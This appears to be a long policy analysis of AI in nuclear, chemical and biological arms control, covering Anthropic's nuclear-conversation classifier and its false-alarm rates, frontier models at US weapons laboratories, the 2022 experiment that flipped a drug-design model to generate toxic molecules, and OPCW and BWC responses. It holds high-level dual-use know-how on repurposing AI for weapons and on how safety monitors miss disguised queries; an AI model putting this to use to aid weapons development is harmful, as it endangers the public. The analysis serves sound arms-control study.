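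Secrecy still makes AI easier to restrict in nuclear weapons work than in biology. Biologists publish genomes and laboratory methods, so anyone who wants to keep dangerous biology out of a model has to decide what to remove and persuade scientists to accept the loss. Weapons laboratories never published their detailed designs or most of their test data, so training data taken from the public internet probably contains little of either. The government also employs people who know the secrets and can recognise them in a model's output.

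History suggests that secrecy delays the spread of nuclear knowledge but does not prevent it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one, the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep quiet about fission before the bomb existed. Another describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years, they produced a design that experts thought credible.

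### Why material matters more than knowledge

The Livermore physicists had a design but no plutonium. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, would remain the main control point even if every design became public. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or separating plutonium gives off detectable emissions or needs large facilities that outsiders can see. A weapon, by contrast, can be assembled in a small laboratory, so inspectors have concentrated on the material.

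A group could try to steal nuclear material instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an industry body, warns that AI might help people overcome the barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a nuclear facility. The research is preliminary, and the Forum expects AI to worsen existing threats more than create new ones. But a filter that screens only for questions about weapons design could miss someone planning a theft.

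### A filter for nuclear conversations

An AI company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because most of its staff are not allowed to know them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains American warheads. Starting in April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous answers from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

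In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish questions about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into software.

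Testing was awkward because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

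The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These results are good, but the test was small. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been concerning (the 3.8 percent overall error rate divided by the 5.2 percent miss rate). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of some 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 80.

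The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than questions from someone who hides their purpose.

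The false-alarm rate matters because hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose a company scans 10 million conversations, and in ten of them someone is seriously seeking help with a weapon. At the detection rate in Anthropic's test, the classifier would catch nine or ten of these. The table shows how many innocent conversations it would also flag.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged for each real one caught |
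|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 38,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 105 |

The top row probably overstates the number of false alarms, because the harmless test prompts were about nuclear subjects, and a conversation about a pasta recipe is much less likely to confuse the classifier. If one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the others, then only 10,000 of the 10 million can produce false alarms. A 3.6 percent rate would produce about 360 of them, or 38 for each real attempt caught. Reviewers could handle that many. But if the company blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would mostly block students, engineers and people reading the news, so the classifier is better suited to choosing conversations for human review.

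Anthropic offered its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which now has a workstream on AI and nuclear risks. There is no public sign that another company has adopted the classifier. The classifier also doesn't help with open-weight models, because no company can monitor conversations when people run the models on their own computers.

Anthropic's relationship with the government has also broken down. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September the company lost its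 legal challenge to that label, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but only someone who knows the secrets can tell the company when the warning signs need updating, and it is unclear whether NNSA still does so.

### Frontier models in the weapons laboratories

Meanwhile, AI companies have supplied their models to the people who design nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI said the nuclear part of this work was meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and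 advice from its researchers with security clearances.

One of the models was to run on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos planned to move to a classified network and share with Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories. By August 2025 it had done so, and Venado was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Claude was also available across Livermore when Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

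The government's stated aims have since gone well beyond securing materials. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to link the laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), NNSA head Brandon Williams wrote that the mission's uses will include improving warhead designs, discovering new materials and speeding up production.

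Williams' main example is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers gave an AI model the specifications, and it generated thousands of designs. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed them down. The engineers refined the remaining designs with the model, people made the final choice, and a 3D printer built the body. In May 2026, scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests. According to NNSA (2026), the method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

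Those figures don't show how much AI can help with a warhead. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and much of the saving came from printing the body in one go instead of machining it piece by piece. Williams estimates the saving per flight test at "perhaps" tenfold. The example is better evidence that a commercial model can do useful engineering on classified computers. Williams does not name the model but says an industry team spent most of a year installing it on Venado, so it was probably OpenAI's. The laboratories use a version with safeguards that the developer configured for national security work.

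The laboratories are expanding this work. NNSA (2026) has announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. In October 2026, Sandia appointed Rob Leland as its first chief AI officer. Leland had directed work on using AI to speed up the engineering of nuclear weapons components and wants to turn the Aires Tide method into an established programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer*.

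OpenAI's published limits on military use would not prevent any of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes three bans from the company's Pentagon contracts, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A warhead designer who uses the model as an assistant does none of these things. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon contracts may not cover them anyway.

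Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. Britain, France, Russia and China also have supercomputers for simulating warheads, but have disclosed little about whether their designers use language models. They have disclosed little about their weapons work in general, so the lack of information is not evidence of restraint.

### What the treaties allow

No treaty that binds a nuclear-armed state prohibits it from using AI on its own warheads. The NPT restricts only what the five nuclear-weapon states give to others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, would ban nuclear explosions but not simulations. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing nuclear weapons by any method, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

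Test bans are also central to the argument for using AI. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and has since relied on simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of old parts to judge whether its warheads would work. Plutonium and explosives change with age, and few of the people who took part in real tests are still working. If AI speeds up the simulations or finds a fault in decades of inspection records, the laboratories can keep old warheads safe and vouch for their reliability without explosive tests. A government that kept AI out of this work might have less safe warheads and a stronger reason to test them.

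But the same models and computers can also help design new weapons, and Williams's article calls for "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government already plans. Williams denies that this means an arms race and describes a "capabilities race", in which the ability to field new weapons quickly discourages rivals from trying to get ahead. This distinction is unlikely to reassure Russian and Chinese planners, who have good reason to want the same ability if it is such a strong deterrent.

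New warhead designs could also put pressure on the test ban. When AI helps to maintain an old warhead, scientists can compare its predictions with records from real explosions. A novel warhead may behave in ways that those records do not cover, so a government would have to trust the computer's predictions or test the weapon. Allison and Herzog raise the more remote possibility that AI will help established nuclear states develop pure-fusion warheads, which would need no uranium or plutonium trigger. Nobody is known to have built one, but success would weaken control over access to those materials, on which the whole nonproliferation system depends.

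A rule that allowed AI for maintaining existing weapons but prohibited it for designing new ones would fit the idea of channelling well. Compliance would be very hard to check, because the same scientists do both kinds of work on the same classified machines. For now, the United States is speeding up the use of AI in its own weapons work while helping to keep weapons knowledge from everyone else.

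### Hiding a programme and finding one

Countries without nuclear weapons would need to make or divert fissile material to build them, and AI could help them do it secretly. Bajema and Zarka mention that AI could optimise the enrichment process or find covert ways to source or divert material. Allison and Herzog add that AI combined with 3D printing might let a country make parts that export controls now prevent it from getting. They also point out that models can develop these abilities without any company intending it. Companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because that sells, and the same training also gives the models skills relevant to weapons.

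As a counterargument, Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery (2025), who doubts that states will find it easy to bring new technologies into a nuclear programme, because complexity and weak institutions held back earlier ones. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work that a government would find skilled users ready to hire. That is plausible for design and planning, but less convincing for running an enrichment plant, where the problems are often mechanical and the plant still needs a building, electricity and uranium.

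Inspectors and intelligence agencies can also use AI. Software can compare satellite images, look for unexplained heat, and search shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear explosions, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. But promising tools can go unused for years while officials validate them and governments argue over sovereignty. The big improvements have tended to follow failures. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and the IAEA gained broader inspection powers only afterwards, in countries that consent to them.

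Allison and Herzog model this contest with two indices. One represents a country's ability to hide a programme and starts at 20. The other represents the world's ability to detect one and starts at 50. The hiding index grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits, while the detection index rises in sudden steps. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In their "moonshot" case, governments invest heavily, detection gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and the detectors also become more reliable.

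They assume a 5 percent chance each year that some country starts a secret programme, rising to as much as 20 percent once hiding one looks easy. The years in the table come from solving their equations for when the two indices meet, assuming no later upgrades to detection. The percentages are the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Doubling time of hiding technology | Hiding overtakes detection, ordinary upgrades | Hiding overtakes detection, moonshot | Undetected programme, ordinary upgrades | Undetected programme, moonshot |
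|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Year 6.3 | Year 10.3 | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | Year 7.2 | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | Year 1.1 | Year 1.4 | 76% | 59% |

On these assumptions, the moonshot delays the crossover by about four years if hiding technology improves slowly, but by only about four months if it improves fast. Even the near-zero risk in the top row depends on ending the calculation at ten years, just before the crossover. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case governments would gain more from controlling exports, limiting the spread of AI models, and reducing countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

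They present the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast, which is wise because the points on its scales don't measure anything observable. The fast case matters most, but its seven-month doubling time comes from progress on AI tasks, and nobody has shown that the ability to conceal an enrichment plant grows nearly that fast. The slower cases are more plausible as long as a secret programme needs a physical plant, and in those cases early spending on detection helps a good deal.

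Detection software also has a base-rate problem. Allison and Herzog count only four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, against an enormous number of innocent shipments and building sites. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the Pentagon, reports that in spring 2026 US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. An inspectorate that acted on false alerts would soon lose the trust of the countries it inspects, so people still have to check each alert against photographs, records or a site visit.

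## Toxic molecules designed by AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Secrecy does much less to restrict chemical weapons than nuclear ones. Drug companies, universities and regulators publish data on which chemicals are toxic to avoid poisoning patients and workers. In 2021, a small American company told an arms control conference how it had looked for poisons using this kind of data and a program for designing medicines.

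### The 2022 paper

The organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Its program normally generates molecules that might work as medicines and penalises any that look poisonous. To see how such misuse might work, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

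Some of the candidates were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the program rated as more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina and Ekins described the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

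All 40,000 candidates were predictions that nobody tested. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) makes clear that nobody made any of the molecules. Software of this type estimates toxicity from data on other chemicals, and its estimates tend to be less reliable for molecules that differ a lot from those chemicals. Ekins and Urbina were uneasy about what they had done and chose not to narrow down the list. So nobody knows how many of the candidates are as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make, store or spread. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the search was working, but they are a poor guide to the other candidates.

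*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of AI in cancer research, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, and that this is a hazard whether or not the particular molecules are toxic.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the result mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that these programmes have repeatedly found that things that seem possible in theory fail in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate on this evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. Both may be right, since a faster search saves little time overall if production is the bottleneck.

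The paper made moderate recommendations. It suggested that developers offer their models through an online interface instead of releasing the code, check users' credentials first, and limit how many molecules each user can generate. This is a form of managed access, in which a provider gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The paper also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who was designing toxic molecules without a medical reason.

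### Why a new molecule is banned but undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use (the "general purpose criterion"), but its routine inspections are based mainly on its schedules of named chemicals. The table shows how inspections were distributed in 2025, using figures from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

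| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that could serve as weapons or precursors | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

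If one of the 40,000 molecules is as toxic as predicted and a government makes it to kill people, it is a chemical weapon under the Convention, even though the treaty's negotiators had never heard of it. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) made this point about the experiment itself. Invernizzi co-wrote both that paper and the one that reported the experiment, so at least one of the people who raised the alarm also accepted that the law already covered the danger.

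But the government would have no routine duty to declare the molecule, because it is on no list. It might have to declare some of the ingredients, but only if they are among the many precursors that the schedules list. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 inspections were at plants that make unlisted chemicals, but those plants qualify for inspection because of their size. Inspectors there check that the plant matches its declaration and makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, but they do not test every product to see if it would make a good weapon.

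Adding new molecules to the lists would not solve this. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, and attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. New entries in Schedule 1 covering Novichoks and some other nerve agents took effect only in 2020. A process that slow cannot keep up with software that generates thousands of candidates overnight. Most of those candidates would not deserve a listing anyway, and publishing the few that did would point other people towards them.

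In February 2026, five European governments said their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that laboratories can also make. Epibatidine is not in the schedules, but the criterion still covers it. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, also covers toxins.

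### The same program in three laboratories

A drug company may have good reasons to generate toxic molecules. It needs to know what to avoid, and some Alzheimer's drugs act on the same target in the body as nerve agents, so its chemists may come close to designing dangerous compounds. The Convention permits research and medical uses if the quantity of the chemical fits the purpose. A small sample for testing would meet that condition, but a company with a warehouse full of the chemical and no product to sell would have difficulty justifying the amount.

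A defence laboratory could run the same program and get the same file. Protection against chemical weapons is also a permitted purpose, so the laboratory may study which new agents an enemy might use and make small amounts to test its masks, detectors and antidotes. Foreign intelligence agencies would struggle to distinguish this work from the first steps of a weapons programme. Meier's advice to be open about AI experiments in biodefence therefore makes sense for chemical defence too. But if the laboratory makes far more of a chemical than its tests require, or starts filling shells with it, the chemical counts as a weapon under the Convention.

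A covert weapons programme probably breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention before it makes any chemical. Parties promise never to develop chemical weapons, and a government that uses design software to pick an agent for its army has arguably begun to do so. Its lawyers could dispute this, because the treaty does not define where development starts. They might also argue that the software is not a chemical weapon. The treaty's definition covers toxic chemicals, their precursors, munitions and equipment designed for using those munitions, so governments do not have to declare design software and inspectors do not count copies of it. A government that supplied the software to help another country's weapons effort would still break its promise not to assist one.

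An investigator who seized all three computers might be unable to tell which was which. The useful evidence would be in purchase orders, quantities, munitions, budgets and what the managers told their staff, and governments would have to find it before condemning an AI-designed weapon.

### What the OPCW's working group found

The OPCW's Director-General gave the keynote speech at the Berlin conference for which Meier wrote *The fast and the deadly*, and announced a working group on AI the following month. The group's 15 members, from 14 countries, studied the subject in 2025. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and makes 16 recommendations. Its findings on misuse are expert judgement, because it draws on published research and 26 presentations rather than trials of how much AI helps an unskilled person.

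The working group paid particular attention to synthesis planning. Chemists usually plan how to make a complicated molecule by working backwards from it to simpler ones until they reach ingredients they can get. AI tools trained on large databases of reactions can do this automatically and generate a complete route with suggested conditions. In the past, anyone who wanted to make a warfare agent needed long practical experience as well as precursors and equipment. According to the working group, the tools reduce the expertise and time needed for planning. Some vendors check who their customers are, while others do little or no checking. Anyone can install the open-source tools on their own computer.

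A planned route may still fail in the laboratory, and fixing it takes the tacit knowledge that Bajema and Zarka's experts considered so important. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for that knowledge. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the operator's robots do the experiment. The working group cites the research organisation RAND, which counted 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also interprets the results and repeatedly chooses the next experiment, with little human help. In 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* described an early example, a language model that could design experiments and carry them out, partly on its own, with robotic equipment.

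These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but the working group expects them to spread as equipment becomes standardised. That would be a problem for officials who look for weapons programmes by watching purchases of chemicals and equipment, because a customer of a cloud laboratory buys neither.

Cloud laboratories could also make misuse easier to catch, a point the working group mentions only briefly. The operator receives every instruction, handles every material and can keep a complete record. This makes a cloud laboratory a better place to stop misuse than a private workshop, provided the operator knows what to look for and has the authority to refuse work. A government's own self-driving laboratory offers no such advantage, because no outsider sees the work. Both types of laboratory are mostly built to run many small experiments, so a military programme would still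 need a production plant.

The working group wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs that national authorities can use. Its draft includes getting toxic chemicals or new variants of them without a legitimate reason, making unusual queries on synthesis platforms, hiding one's identity when asking sensitive questions, and rapidly trying out new precursors. A young drug company might show several of these signs, because it tries new molecules quickly, asks unusual questions, and hides its targets from competitors. False alarms could therefore far outnumber real cases, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Only the companies that run the platforms can see the signs that appear there, so the OPCW would not learn of them unless the companies told their governments. Software that runs offline leaves no record with anyone.

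### Recommendations that might slow misuse

None of the 16 recommendations would forbid anything, and the working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The recommendation closest to slowing the use of AI is that the OPCW keep a current list of companies that offer AI synthesis planning, with special attention to products anyone can use without verification, and talk to those companies about the risks. The warning signs belong in the same category, as do plans to monitor automated laboratories and to work with AI developers and scientific journals.

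The body of the report describes stronger measures, which the working group borrowed from proposals for biological AI models. Vendors could verify users' identity and purpose, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. General chatbots already have such safeguards, but specialised chemistry tools often do not. The OPCW can only encourage these measures, but its member governments could require them, since the convention obliges them to pass national laws implementing the ban.

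The working group does not estimate how long any of this would delay a weapons project. Someone who depends on a commercial website and is turned away might spend weeks learning to use an open-source tool, or might give up. A chemist who already runs such a tool, or a government with its own programmers, would lose no time.

Checks by the companies that make the chemicals would do more. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) warned that many companies synthesise chemicals to order, with "few if any checks" to stop them from making new and extremely toxic ones, as King's College London reports. None of the working group's recommendations mentions these companies, which is a serious omission. A manufacturer that asked who its customer was, and ran its own toxicity prediction on every unfamiliar order, could stop a dangerous molecule whether a person or a program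 had designed it. It would also catch customers who had used open-source software, whom software vendors cannot reach.

Another approach is to hide some of the data. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes this because anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can now use machine learning in chemistry. Censorship might work for new measurements of exceptionally toxic chemicals, which few people need. It is less promising for toxicity data in general, because much of that data is already public, and drug designers and safety regulators use it for purposes that Article XI protects.

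### AI for inspectors

Most of the other recommendations are channelling, and the OPCW could carry out many of them with its own staff and budget. The most practical one deals with the declarations that about 90 governments send the OPCW, in six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, and staff have to type in the data from these. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The working group wants AI to digitise and translate the documents, extract the data and store it in a searchable form, with a person approving every record.

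This would let inspectors spot things they now easily miss, such as when one country declares that it exported a listed chemical but its trading partner never declares the import. The IAEA is already developing similar tools for its own reports, using computers with no outside connection. The working group recommends starting with a small trial. But better records of listed chemicals would not reveal an unlisted one. The system would mainly give staff more time for other work.

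AI could help most with new molecules by making them easier to identify. A laboratory commonly identifies an unknown substance by breaking its molecules into fragments and comparing the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals, which fails if the substance is not in the library. AI models can predict the patterns of chemicals that nobody has measured, so the OPCW could build a library of possible future agents and recognise one the first time somebody used it. Scientists would still want to confirm the match against a real sample. The working group also warns that someone might design a chemical to fool an AI detector, which is a good reason to combine several sensors that measure different properties.

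The working group recommends training simulations in which AI varies the scenario while inspectors use their real detectors and protective equipment. It also proposes a secure chatbot that could quickly give inspectors technical information about a device or chemical process. Neither proposal would change what inspectors have the right to see.

The boldest proposal is for the OPCW to use the same kinds of tools a weapons designer might, exploring the chemicals related to known warfare agents and looking for ways of making such agents that the schedules don't cover. Governments could use the results to find gaps in the schedules and decide which antidotes and detectors to work on, but the results would also be very useful to anyone planning an attack. In March 2026 the OPCW reported blocking more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous October, along with an advanced malware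 campaign. It should not begin this work until it is confident it can keep the results secret, and it may be wiser to leave the most sensitive parts to a few national laboratories that already handle such secrets.

### Whether design is the real problem

Bajema and Zarka's respondents largely thought that the hard parts of a chemical weapon are the materials and the production, so a sceptic could say that this attention to molecules is misplaced. Brackmann and colleagues, citing the chemist Marc-Michael Blum, add that chemists have already published parts of the routes to traditional agents, which makes those agents easier to use than new ones.

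Recent violations support the sceptic. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. In Ukraine, OPCW teams have several times confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. These attacks required no new chemistry, so slowing AI would not have prevented them.

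The obstacles to enforcement in Syria have also been mostly physical. By March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved, and inspectors might need to visit more than 100 sites. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Officials told them that the cylinders were gone and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. AI might help the OPCW read the 50,000 pages of documents that Syria handed over that month, but it could not have prevented the loss of the cylinders.

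The sceptic's case is weaker for assassinations. A killer needs very little poison, so mass production is no obstacle, and doctors and investigators may not recognise an unfamiliar poison. Britain blames Russia for the Novichok attack in Salisbury and says it is highly likely that Russia killed Navalny with epibatidine. Neither poison required AI, but the two cases suggest that a government may want an unusual poison even though the old agents work. AI could give such a government more options. Restrictions on commercial software would hardly affect it, because it has its own chemists and computers, so better identification of unfamiliar poisons is the more useful response.

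Terrorists and lone poisoners have little use for a new molecule but might benefit from help in making a known one, so in their case synthesis planning and remote laboratories are more worrying than the 2022 experiment. They also need suppliers, and sellers of precursors, custom manufacturers and cloud laboratories can all refuse them. Restrictions at those businesses would probably cause the most delay.

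### From the working group to the 2028 review

When the Director-General presented the report to the OPCW's Executive Council on 10 March, it still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board and then his own endorsement. A new Director-General, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, took over in July. The member states held their annual conference in The Hague from 23 to 27 November. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists the budget, elections to the Council, the implementation of the convention in 2025 and international cooperation among the main business, but not AI.

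Britain raised AI in its speech, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It said that AI could support scientific analysis and peaceful chemistry but might also alter the risk of proliferation, and that the OPCW should anticipate such changes instead of reacting to them. The speech does not mention the working group's recommendations. The practical steps it welcomes are a revised budget for 2027, more money for the work in Syria, a return to 241 industry inspections a year and a stronger capacity to analyse toxins. Better toxin analysis would help in a case like Navalny's. The extra inspections are not assured, since the OPCW had warned in March that rising costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 210 planned for 2026.

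Britain wants the next review conference, in 2028, to make "substantial reform" to verification, and wants members to prepare for it in the meantime. Digitising declarations and training inspectors with simulations can go ahead under ordinary budgets. Asking inspectors to look routinely for unlisted agents would be much more contentious. Companies would have to reveal more about products they want to keep confidential, and governments that already dispute the OPCW's findings would have to agree to give it more access. The last two review conferences, in 2018 and 2023, ended without a consensus final document.

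## The Biological Weapons Convention and the plan to verify it with AI

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban also covers AI-designed weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, not even ones with limited rights like the OPCW's. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to check whether countries comply with it. The proposal is the clearest attempt so far at channelling, because it would use AI to address the treaty's greatest weakness without restricting anyone's AI.

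### A ban without inspectors

Governments negotiated the convention around 1970, when many of them thought germs made poor weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon had renounced the American programme in November 1969, and US officials could accept a treaty without inspections because they thought cheating by another country would do the United States little military harm. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory anyway. Negotiators settled for a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where either superpower could veto an investigation.

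After joining the convention, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian work. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. UN inspectors were uncovering another secret programme in Iraq at about the same time, and in 1994 the convention's parties set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol. The draft protocol would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and created an organisation to visit them and investigate suspected violations.

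The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that a country that cheated would leave its weapons work out of its declaration, while honest countries would expose their biodefence programmes and companies' trade secrets to visitors. Supporters replied that visits would make it risky to hide weapons work in a declared vaccine plant, and that investigators could also go to undeclared sites. The objection was a fair criticism of relying on visits alone, but the United States offered no other way to check compliance.

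Biology would have made verification hard in any case. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, but microbes multiply, so a quantity too small to count can become a large stock. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the equipment and processes for making a medicine can also make a weapon. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), part of a series of daily reports from the treaty's meetings, gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many people feared. The drawbacks of germs as weapons are probably part of the reason too.

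### Voluntary declarations

The convention has no inspections, but in 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures. The reports cover each country's high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons work. The parties describe the reports as a political duty, but a government that sends nothing faces no penalty.

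By 9 December 2025, 117 governments had submitted a report for that year, the sixth consecutive record number according to CBW Events. The convention has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), so about 62 percent submitted a report and 72 did not. Some of those that did not have little to declare or too few officials to complete the forms.

Nobody checks the reports that do arrive. The convention's Implementation Support Unit, a UN office with four staff, collects and circulates them but has no authority to verify them. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year while its weapons programme was still running. A report is therefore most useful as a record of what a government is willing to say, which other governments can compare with what they know from other sources. AI could make that comparison much faster.

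### Trump's proposal

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments overseas. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

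The United States gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace who was responsible. He also mentioned better screening of DNA orders. He said AI might "possibly" support verification one day, but when he discussed verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the officials avoided the question.

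The Trench concludes that Trump had no concrete system in mind. Later events support this. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea in December, and just before the August 2026 session the only paper any government had submitted was from Iran, on a different subject.

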